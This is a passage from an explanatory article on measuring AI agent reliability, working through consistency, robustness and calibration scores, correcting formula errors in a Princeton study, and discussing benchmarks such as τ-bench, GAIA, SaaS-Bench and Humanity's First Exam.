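The last term is the bias. For the erratic agent with five runs, it is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4/5 = 0.192, which raises the expected score from 0.04 to 0.23.

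| Runs per task | Erratic agent's expected score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 |

An evaluator who ran this agent twice per task would report far higher consistency than one who ran it ten times, so consistency scores from different numbers of runs can't be compared directly.

The bias is easy to remove. If S is the published score and every task had K runs, the unbiased estimate is

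Corrected score = (K × S − 1)/(K − 1)

For the erratic agent, (5 × 0.232 − 1)/4 recovers 0.04. An evaluator with the individual results can get the same answer by taking the share of pairs of runs that agree, doubling it and subtracting 1. The result for a single task can be negative (three successes in five runs gives −0.2), and the evaluator should keep negative values, because rounding them up to zero would reintroduce the bias.

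The GPT-5.4-mini web agent from the start of this section has an outcome consistency of 0.83 over three runs. An agent on Princeton's dashboard has the same score over five runs. After correction, the web agent scores 0.75 and the Princeton agent 0.79.

The Princeton researchers deliberately chose the uncorrected score because, they say, they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate what a larger set would show. That is a reasonable aim, and it doesn't harm their ranking, since every agent had five runs per task. But most readers want to know what will happen on the next run, so the corrected score is better for them. Like accuracy, it also needs a standard error.

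### The error in the preprint

The February 2026 preprint of the Princeton study used a different, incorrect formula. It divided the sample variance of a task's results by p̂(1 − p̂), then subtracted the ratio from 1. For pass-or-fail results, the sample variance always equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). With five runs (K = 5), the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The formula gave each of these tasks a score of −0.25, which the researchers' code clipped to 0.

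Each task scored 1 if all its runs agreed and 0 otherwise, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs got no more credit than one that succeeded in three. Four readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently spotted the mistake.

The old formula's underlying fault was that it compared a task's variance with p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at the same success rate. For pass-or-fail results, the success rate fixes the variance, so the comparison could not show whether runs agreed. On the dashboard, Princeton's researchers blame the K/(K − 1) factor in the sample variance, but that is only part of the explanation. Without the factor, the ratio would have been exactly 1 and every mixed task would still have scored 0. The new formula works because the researchers also replaced p̂(1 − p̂) in the denominator with the constant 1/4.

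Princeton University's *Methodology* page, which documents the dashboard's scores, gave the same faulty formula. Some published figures also come from that formula, including the outcome consistency of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues reported in their plain-language account of the draft. Those figures can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, but they are not comparable with the corrected scores.

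### Actions and their order

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fulfils orders, sometimes charging the customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards. Both routes work if nothing goes wrong, but if the agent charges first and is interrupted before checking, the customer may have paid for an item that is out of stock. Varying routes also make an agent harder to audit.

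The study uses two trajectory scores. The action-mix score compares how often each type of action occurs across runs, ignoring order. It is one minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of runs. The divergence is 0 when two runs use actions in the same proportions and 1 when they have no actions in common.

Suppose one run consists of a search and a file read, and another of a search and a calculation. The average of the two runs is 1/2 search, 1/4 read and 1/4 calculation. A run's distance from this average is the sum, over its actions, of each action's share of the run times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to its average share. For the first run, this is 1/2 × log₂(1) for the search plus 1/2 × log₂(2) for the read, or 0.5. The second run's distance is also 0.5. The divergence is the mean of the two distances, 0.5, so the action-mix score is 0.5.

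The action-order score uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The score is 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence). If one run goes "check stock, charge card, ship" and another goes "charge card, check stock, ship", the edit distance is 2, so the action-order score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The action-mix score is 1 because both runs contain the same actions.

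Neither score reflects which differences matter. Reading two files in the opposite order lowers the action-order score as much as charging a card too early. The action-mix score counts types of action, so two searches for unrelated things count as the same.

The paper and Princeton University's methodology page also define the scores differently. The paper compares all pairs of runs, whereas the page compares only pairs of successful runs, on the grounds that failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. A task that the agent solves only once in five runs is therefore excluded, so a weak agent's score depends only on the few tasks it can solve repeatedly. The page also takes the square root of the divergence, which would lower the search example from 0.50 to 0.29. It is unclear from the two descriptions which version produced the published scores.

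### Cost and time

Resource consistency measures how much cost, duration and number of actions vary between runs. For each resource, the evaluator divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. The score is e raised to minus the average of these coefficients. If an agent's runs on a task cost $2 on average with a standard deviation of $1, the coefficient is 0.5 and the score for cost is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If the cost never varied, the score would be 1.

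The two descriptions also disagree about which runs to include. In the paper's worked example, Rabanser and colleagues include only successful runs, so that failures don't distort the figure, while the methodology page includes all runs. The choice could matter a good deal for an agent that gives up early on some attempts, since counting those cheap failures would make its costs look more variable.

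### What the Princeton study found

In late November 2026, Princeton's dashboard gave these ranges for its fifteen agents:

| Score | Lowest and highest agent | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.55 to 0.87 | After correction, two runs agree 72% to 92% of the time |
| Action mix | 0.77 to 0.90 | Runs use broadly similar types of action |
| Action order | 0.58 to 0.78 | About 22% to 42% of steps need editing to match another run |
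| Resources | 0.68 to 0.81 | Cost, time and similar measures typically vary by 21% to 39% of their mean |

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. Whether that is fair depends on what the agent is used for. Even the most consistent agent gave different results on about one pair of runs in twelve, which is a lot for an airline deciding refunds. But that is much better than chance for an agent with 79% accuracy, since one with a 79% chance of success on every task would give different results on one pair in three.

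The agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. The researchers call this "what but not when" and attribute it to weak planning. The paper's formulas partly guarantee this pattern, because any difference in the mix of actions is also a difference in the sequence, so the action-order score can never be higher than the action-mix score. The size of the gap, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.19, is more informative than its existence, but some of it may come from harmless reordering.

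Resource use varied most on GAIA, where agents browse the open web and may need very different numbers of steps to find the same fact. It also became less predictable on harder tasks. Gemini and Claude models in particular took many more actions on those tasks, which the researchers describe as a "try harder" strategy. To show why this matters, they describe a hypothetical data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. The typical variation in the table is far smaller, but an average can still hide a few very expensive runs, so anyone setting a budget also needs to know the highest observed cost.

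Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, although larger models did better on calibration, robustness and safety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs, but they did not test this. Temperature could also explain the result, since many of the most capable models in the study are reasoning models, whose temperature the researchers could not set to zero. Another possible explanation is that smaller models fail more tasks, and failing a task consistently raises the consistency score.

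### Agents that fail consistently

An agent that fails every task in every run has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. The least accurate of the fifteen agents on Princeton's dashboard solved only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. Only the four most accurate agents scored higher.

Under the formula, an agent with overall accuracy m must score at least (2m − 1)², however its successes are spread across tasks. This minimum is 0.44 at 16.7% accuracy and zero at 50%. Outcome consistency is cleanly separate from accuracy only when the agents being compared have the same accuracy, as the steady and erratic agents do, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their scores as independent of accuracy.

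A model can therefore improve and still get a lower consistency score. If a new model succeeds in half its attempts at a task that the old model always failed, its true consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0. A developer could also raise the score by making an agent give up on every task it solves only 30% of the time. The Princeton study reports slow progress on consistency, and some of that slowness may come from models that have begun to solve hard tasks but don't yet solve them every time.

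The formula also compares grades rather than answers, so different wrong answers count as consistent. In 2024, a New York City chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a low outcome consistency score would have exposed the problem, but if all ten answers were wrong, the formula would give the chatbot a 1. To catch this kind of inconsistency, an evaluator has to compare the answers themselves.

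The problem is worst on benchmarks that agents almost never complete. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software, such as accounting and customer-management systems. Most tasks take over 100 steps and involve several applications. The best agents fully completed only 3.8% of them, so every agent's pass-or-fail outcome consistency must be at least 0.85.

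The benchmark also gives partial credit for the steps an agent gets right, and on some tasks those scores varied widely between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task, handling a staff grievance, three times, with the software reset to the same starting state each time. It scored 0 on one run. On another, it finished part of the work in the personnel system, then stalled, and scored 0.214. On the remaining run, it did everything except set up an event in the ticketing system, and scored 0.679.

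On a task about reimbursing expenses, three agents had quite different patterns:

| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Qwen did far better than Gemini in the first run but worse in the third, so an evaluator who saw only one of those runs would have ranked them differently depending on which it was. But no agent completed the task in any run, so all three were perfectly consistent when graded pass or fail.

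Shi and colleagues trace these swings to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unhelpful approach may not have enough steps left to recover. Shi and colleagues chose these two tasks as case studies, so swings this large may not be typical. Across the four models they tested repeatedly, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average partial score by about 8 points.

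A simple way to separate consistent success from consistent failure is to report how many tasks an agent solved always, sometimes and never. Hajimiri and colleagues published the figures needed for this. Their "any-of-3" is the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three runs, and "all-of-3" is the share it solved every time. These are pass@3 and pass^3, estimated from exactly three runs. For the plain agent on the shopping tasks, they give:

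| Model | Solved in all three runs | Solved in one or two | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.2% | 11.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 38.5% | 15.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 27.8% | 18.7% | 53.5% |

Gemini and Qwen each solved 54% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, but Gemini solved a larger share in all three. Hajimiri and colleagues also tested three more elaborate agents, which store lessons or reusable skills from earlier tasks, but these were no more consistent overall. Across all twelve combinations of agent and model, the gap between any-of-3 and all-of-3 ranged from 11 to 19 percentage points.

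With only three runs, "always" and "never" are provisional. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will succeed three times in a row about half the time, so more runs would probably produce failures on some of the tasks in the first column.

### When variation is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time isn't very useful, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may cope better when one way is blocked. Training can also benefit from variety, because a model has to try different strategies to discover better ones.

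Rabanser and colleagues accept all of this. They reply that people should interpret a profile according to what the job requires, and can give a score less weight, leave it out, or use it only to diagnose problems. A team that runs a coding agent inside an automated build system will probably want identical requests to produce identical results. A team that builds a brainstorming tool can raise the temperature and ignore the loss of consistency.

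The reply is convincing for trajectory scores, which are best treated as diagnostic unless someone has to audit or interrupt the agent's work. Princeton's combined consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources, so someone who doesn't care how an agent reaches its answers will find the separate scores more useful.

The objection is weaker for outcomes, because a brainstorming tool can give different ideas on every run and still succeed every time. Outcome consistency falls only when some runs succeed and others fail. Even that mix can be preferable to consistent failure where retrying is easy, as the erratic agent's pass@5 of 99% illustrates.

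Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent could explore different strategies during development, then follow one consistent plan once it is in use. They describe the idea as speculative.

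## Robustness: whether small changes alter the result

Consistency scores come from giving an agent exactly the same task again. Robustness scores come from changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a request or the format of a date. Such a change is called a perturbation, and Rabanser and colleagues score an agent by how much of its accuracy survives:

Robustness = accuracy with the perturbation / accuracy without it, up to a maximum of 1

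An agent that normally solves 60% of its tasks but only 54% when they are reworded scores 0.90. If it solves 66% after rewording, the cap keeps its score at 1. The researchers calculate separate scores for rewording, format changes and tool faults, and average the three.

### The three tests

To test the effect of rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task. They defined four styles, and their main results use the "naturalistic" one, which imitates how people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, according to the latest census, became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". On τ-bench, they also instructed the simulated customer to keep using the new style for the rest of the conversation.

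The format test changes how the agent's tools present information. The airline database in τ-bench normally gives a departure time as "14:00:00" in a field named "scheduled_departure_time_est". In the altered version, the field is "scheduledDepartureTimeEst", the time is "2:00 PM", and the record is nested one level deeper. The agent must also call its tools with new parameter names, such as "reservationId" instead of "reservation_id".

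On GAIA, the format test also changes the question. In the published example, "2024-01-15" becomes "January 15, 2024", "Paris" becomes "paris", and the question gains a "Please" and a "Thank you". The GAIA format score therefore partly measures robustness to rewording, which already has its own score.

Rabanser and colleagues test robustness to faults by making each tool call fail at random with a probability of 20%. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections make up 90% of the faults, and the other 10% return truncated, garbled or empty data. They give the example of a research assistant whose search returns a "service unavailable" error. A robust agent retries, switches to another search engine if necessary, and mentions any missing source in its report. A brittle one may conclude that there are no results, or invent some.

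The fault test is probably much gentler than the 20% figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before it tells the agent anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. The agent then sees a failure on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls has an 81% chance of seeing no failure at all, compared with 11% if every injected fault reached it. Truncated, garbled or empty data, which an agent could mistake for a real answer, would appear about once in 500 calls. (The accompanying text describes the retries as the agent's own, which would be a harder test.)

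### Where the ratio misleads

Capping the ratio at 1 biases the score downward. Random variation between runs is about as likely to raise the ratio above 1 as to lower it below 1, but with the cap, only the decreases affect the score.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 26 tasks, and rewording makes no difference to it. With five runs per task in each condition, each accuracy figure comes from 130 runs and has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/130), or 4.3 points. That is about 7% of the accuracy itself, so the ratio of the two figures has a standard deviation of about 0.10. Capping the ratio at 1 lowers its average by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the agent's expected score is about 0.96, although its true robustness is 1. One in twenty such agents would score below 0.85. The expected score would be about 0.92 with a single run per task, and about 0.98 on GAIA, with 165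 tasks and five runs each.

The bias is smaller for agents whose results vary less between runs. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for the model on the 26 τ-bench tasks. With five runs per condition, an agent that consistent would be expected to score about 0.98 if rewording made no difference. GPT-5.2 scored 0.872, a bigger drop than variation between runs would usually produce.

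Evaluators can avoid the bias by publishing both accuracy figures and the uncapped ratio, with an interval.

A ratio can also make a weak agent look good. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives the model a perfect 1.000 for rewording and 0.98 for robustness overall, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5.2. But Claude 3 Haiku originally solved only 20.5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 solved about 53% after rewording. For someone choosing between the two, accuracy after rewording matters more than the fraction of the original accuracy retained.

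### Flip rate and worst wording

Gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. Suppose an agent always solves the same six of ten tasks in their original wording. After rewording, it fails three of those six but solves three of the other four. Its accuracy is 60% both times, so its robustness is a perfect 1, even though the result changed on six of the ten tasks.

The flip rate, which is the share of tasks whose result changes, would show this, and in the example it is 60%. But when an agent's results vary between runs, some flips would have happened even without the change. The erratic agent from the previous section gives different results on 48% of tasks between two identical runs.

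The evaluator therefore has to subtract the ordinary disagreement between runs. Let p be the agent's chance of solving a task with the original wording and q its chance with the new wording.

- A run in one wording and a run in the other disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
- Two runs in the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).
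- The difference between these is (p − q)².

If rewording lowers the chance of success on a task from 90% to 50%, runs in different wordings disagree 50% of the time, while runs in the same wording disagree 34% of the time on average. The difference is 16 percentage points, or 0.16, which is the square of the 0.4 drop in the chance of success. The excess flip rate is the average of this difference over all tasks. It is zero for an agent that rewording doesn't affect, and gains on some tasks can't cancel losses on others because the changes are squared. Estimating it requires at least two runs per task in each wording. A report should also list gains and losses separately, because a user will mind the losses more.

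Averaging success rates over several paraphrases hides consistent failures on particular wordings. An agent might always succeed with four paraphrases of a task and always fail with the fifth. Its average is 80%, but a customer who uses the fifth wording will never get help. To show such failures, an evaluator can find each task's lowest success rate across its wordings, then average those rates over all tasks.

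The worst case is even more sensitive to noise than the capped ratio. If an agent has a 60% chance of success with every wording, and an evaluator runs each of five paraphrases five times, the lowest observed success rate will average about 35%. A fair comparison would use the lowest success rate among five batches of five runs in the original wording.

### Whether a paraphrase preserves the task

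All these measures assume that the new wording means the same as the original. To answer the original Eiffel Tower question, the agent has to work out that the tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. One of the published paraphrases includes both names, so the agent only has to look up a population. Another uses the phrase "capital city where eiffel tower is", which reveals that the tower is in the capital.

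Paraphrases can also lose information. In an airline example, a customer with three checked bags becomes one who will have "a few bags with me", three in total. An agent could reasonably take these for hand luggage, book no checked bags and fail the task. (This paraphrase is in the study's "strong" style, which the main results don't use.)

A paraphrase that gives away a step makes the task easier and can hide an agent's sensitivity to wording, while one that drops a detail can make a robust agent look fragile. The filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting debris and paraphrases shorter than ten characters, so it would catch neither mistake. A few examples can't show how common these mistakes are, but readers can judge if a report includes its paraphrases, who checked them, and how many they rejected.

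### What the Princeton study found

In late November 2026, Princeton's dashboard gave these robustness scores for its fifteen agents:

| Perturbation | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Format changes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models score near the ceiling on robustness to faults and format changes, and differ mainly in how well they handle rewording. They find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but do worse when a request is rephrased. This is less surprising if the agents rarely encountered a failure.

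The researchers acknowledge that their perturbations cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use. They didn't test database migrations, new versions of a tool's interface or changing document layouts. Their format test used the middle of three intensity levels, not the most severe, which abbreviates names (for example, "flight_number" becomes "flt_no") and adds irrelevant material. A score near 1 on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent would keep working after a real software update.

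Some agents scored well below the ceiling. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, a June 2026 table of twelve agents, gives scores as low as 0.77 for faults, 0.67 for format changes and 0.60 for rewording. The low scores were mostly among weaker agents, and all three agents with an accuracy above 60% scored at least 0.87 on every test. The March 2026 version of Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page gives that older model 0.806 for faults and 0.737 for rewording on τ-bench.

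Rewording did less damage on τ-bench than on GAIA. The eight most robust agents in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scored between 0.84 and 0.98 for rewording, though with only 26 tasks, many of the differences between them could be noise. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between robustness and task difficulty.

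### Humanity's First Exam

For models newer than those in the Princeton study, the best evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November 2026 that combines repeated runs with small changes to the task. It is designed to measure how often leading models fail at things most people find easy. One task shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

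The benchmark has 544 prompts, 316 of them with images, in 136 families of four. Each family has a "seed" prompt and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture while testing the same skill. The correct answer may differ between variants, so the changes go beyond paraphrasing. Models answer in a single turn, without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the answers against a reference.

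The main score is family pass^4, the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly in each of four runs. Each model attempts each prompt six times. If c of the six attempts are correct, the prompt's pass^4 is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), using the counting formula from the previous section. That gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. The researchers multiply the four prompts' values together, then average over all families. A family in which a model makes one mistake in 24 attempts scores 0.33, and one with a single mistake on each of two prompts scores 0.11.

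Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the top five and a selection of the rest, each at its highest tested reasoning setting:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 on single prompts | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
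| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Kelly and colleagues point out that the gap should widen, because one mistake in 16 answers fails a family. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on every answer would score only 85% on family pass^4. Some of Opus's shortfall also comes from refusals, which count as failures. If refusals and the few answers that hit a length limit had counted as correct, its family pass^4 would have been 67.4%.

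The paper also reports a "Family Reliability Gap", which is the chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right minus family pass^4. That chance is at least 98.5% for all 18 models, so the gap, which ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points, adds almost no information beyond family pass^4.

Low family scores can come from run-to-run variation as well as from sensitivity to the changes. On average, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from prompts that it got right only some of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly varied between runs: it had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right. Most of its failures were on prompts it always got wrong, though it could solve others in the same family.

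Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the related ones. If failures within a family were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, only slightly below the actual 80.5%. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts. So a developer who tests one version of a task learns less about the others than they might expect.

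Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Another language model assigned these error labels, though labels from a second one gave almost the same share. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

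#### How selection affects the figures

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They applied the same rule to the variants, with two more models on the panel. Later, they cut each family from five prompts to four, usually by dropping a flagged variant or the one that models found easiest. The benchmark therefore contains only prompts that at least one model had already failed, and a model with a family pass^4 of 80.5% presumably mishandles far fewer than a fifth of simple everyday requests.

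Selection also weakens the paper's finding that seeds and variants are about equally difficult. Since both had to make a model fail, some similarity is built in. Selection affects comparisons between models less. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so nobody chose prompts because those models failed them. But some of these are successors to models on the panel and may share their weaknesses.

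People also make mistakes on these tasks. Four people attempted each seed, and the researchers discarded seeds that fewer than three solved. On the remaining seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time, slightly below the pass@1 of each of the top twelve models on the full set. The researchers didn't test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a task, so there is no human family pass^4. If each attempt had an independent 90.8% chance of success, a person would get 16 in a row right 21% of the time.

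The benchmark also shows how hard it is to write variants that preserve a task. After the human test, reviewers removed 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. The paper doesn't break the removals down by cause, but their number is a reason for caution about machine-written paraphrases that nobody has checked.

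### Is prompt sensitivity a grading artefact?

Researchers worried about prompt wording before agent benchmarks existed. In a large study, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in accuracy between versions of a prompt. Several groups, including Sclar and colleagues (2023), reported that changing the prompt could change how models ranked. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) proposed an index of prompt sensitivity in *POSIX* and complained that the documents released with new models often didn't mention the subject.

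*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity came from the grading. Many earlier evaluations searched a model's output for an answer in a fixed format, so a correct answer in another format counted as wrong. Others checked which of the listed options the model gave the highest probability, without looking at a written answer. Both methods can give different scores for different prompts even when the model's understanding of the question hasn't changed.

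Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. They graded the answers with traditional methods where these existed, and again with a language model judge that checked for the right meaning. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under traditional grading. The standard deviation was 28 points under traditional grading and 0.5 points with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order.

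A grader can give stable results without a language model. On a set of mathematics problems, the traditional grader used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were as stable as those of the language-model judge.

This is good evidence that rigid grading exaggerated the effect of wording on average accuracy, but weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all twelve templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same grade under every template. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge the figure was 86%, so one question in seven changed between right and wrong at least once, although the model's overall accuracy barely moved. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, 48% of questions changed. These rates of change are higher than they would be between two wordings,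 because twelve templates give each question more chances to change. But they still show gains and losses cancelling out, which a robustness ratio hides.

The study also tested milder changes than the Princeton study did. Its templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. Its models, none newer than April 2025, answered single questions without tools.

The 2026 results give each side some support. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the researchers reworded its tasks. τ-bench grades mainly by the final state of a database, so the phrasing of an agent's answer can explain little of any loss there. The losses were larger on GAIA, which requires a nearly exact match with a short reference answer. A casually worded question might lead an agent to answer "about 2 million" when the reference answer is an exact figure. That would be a grading artefact,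 but the losses could equally come from agents misreading the question, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest. Regrading the saved answers with a more flexible grader would help distinguish between these explanations.

Rigid grading can't explain much of the failure on Humanity's First Exam. Its judge accepts equivalent answers, and when Kelly and colleagues had another model audit the failures, it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as potentially correct or defensible. However, the failures don't all reflect sensitivity to small changes, because different models tended to fail the same prompts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. Reviewers had checked that the four prompts were consistent and unambiguous, but that variant was still a harder task for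 these models.

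## Predictability: whether confidence tracks success

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to work with if users can tell when it is likely to fail. The predictability scores measure whether they can use the agent's stated confidence to do so.

### How evaluators obtain a confidence rating

After an agent finishes a task, Rabanser and colleagues ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with the full history of its run still in its context. For GAIA, they tell the agent to consider whether it found clear information, ran into errors, checked several sources and matched the requested answer format. They label 0 to 20 "likely incorrect" and 81 to 100 "very confident", and ask for only the number. If the reply contains no usable number, the software derives a rating from the number of errors during the run.

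The researchers considered three alternatives to self-rating. One uses internal signals, such as the probabilities a model gives its tokens, but providers of the leading commercial models don't expose these. Another trains a separate predictor, which requires labelled examples and works only for the model it was trained on. The third has a second model judge the run, which adds cost and delay. Self-rating is the cheapest option for people who use frontier models through standard interfaces. The researchers overstate the case when they conclude that it is the only one, since these people can also pay for a second model's opinion, or run a task several times and see whether the answers agree.

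### Three scores on ten tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, succeeds on six, and gives these ratings:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points | 3 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.84 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points | 2 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7² = 1.16 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points | 1 × 0.6² + 1 × 0.4² = 0.52 |

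**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the observed success rate. The evaluator sorts the ratings into ten bins of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks in its bin. Here the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. The calibration score is one minus that, or 0.84.

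**Discrimination**, which statisticians call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that the success has the higher rating. The ten tasks give 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher rating in 11 pairs, and the ratings are equal in 8. Counting ties as half gives (11 + 4)/24, or 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

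**The Brier score** is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. The squared differences in the table add up to 2.52 and average 0.252. The score is again one minus the average, which gives 0.75.

Agents often repeat the same few confidence values, so the treatment of ties affects the discrimination score. The formula in the Princeton paper gives ties no credit. Under that formula, the example's discrimination would fall to 0.46, and an agent that always states the same confidence would score 0. Princeton University's methodology page follows the usual convention of counting ties as half.

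Calibration error has a bias like the one in outcome consistency, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent with 100 independent runs, spread evenly over confidence ratings of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, would have an expected calibration error of about 0.07, not zero.

### Why the Brier score rises with accuracy

If an agent succeeds with probability p and states confidence c, its expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The error is smallest when c equals p, so an agent can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. But the first term doesn't depend on c, and it shrinks as p approaches 1. A more accurate agent can therefore get a better Brier score without being any better at telling which tasks it failed.

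The first two agents below are invented. The other two are unnamed agents from *Benchmark*, Princeton's results page for GAIA.

| Agent | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0 |
| States 70% for every success, 30% for every failure | 50% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| GAIA agent | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | −0.21 |
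| GAIA agent | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The two invented agents have the same Brier score, even though the first agent's confidence ratings contain no information about individual tasks and the second's separate successes from failures perfectly. The two real agents also tie on Brier score, although the less accurate one has better calibration and much better discrimination.

The skill score in the last column removes the effect of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on prediction-market questions, defines it against a forecaster who always states the base rate, meaning the overall share of successes. For an agent with accuracy m, that forecaster's Brier error is m(1 − m), so

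Skill score = 1 − (Brier error)/(m(1 − m))

A perfect set of ratings scores 1, and a constant rating equal to the agent's accuracy scores 0. The agent with ten tasks scores 1 − 0.252/0.24 = −0.05, so a constant rating of 60% would have scored slightly better than its own ratings.

A formula that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits to Murphy (1973) shows why:

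Brier error = m(1 − m) + miscalibration − resolution

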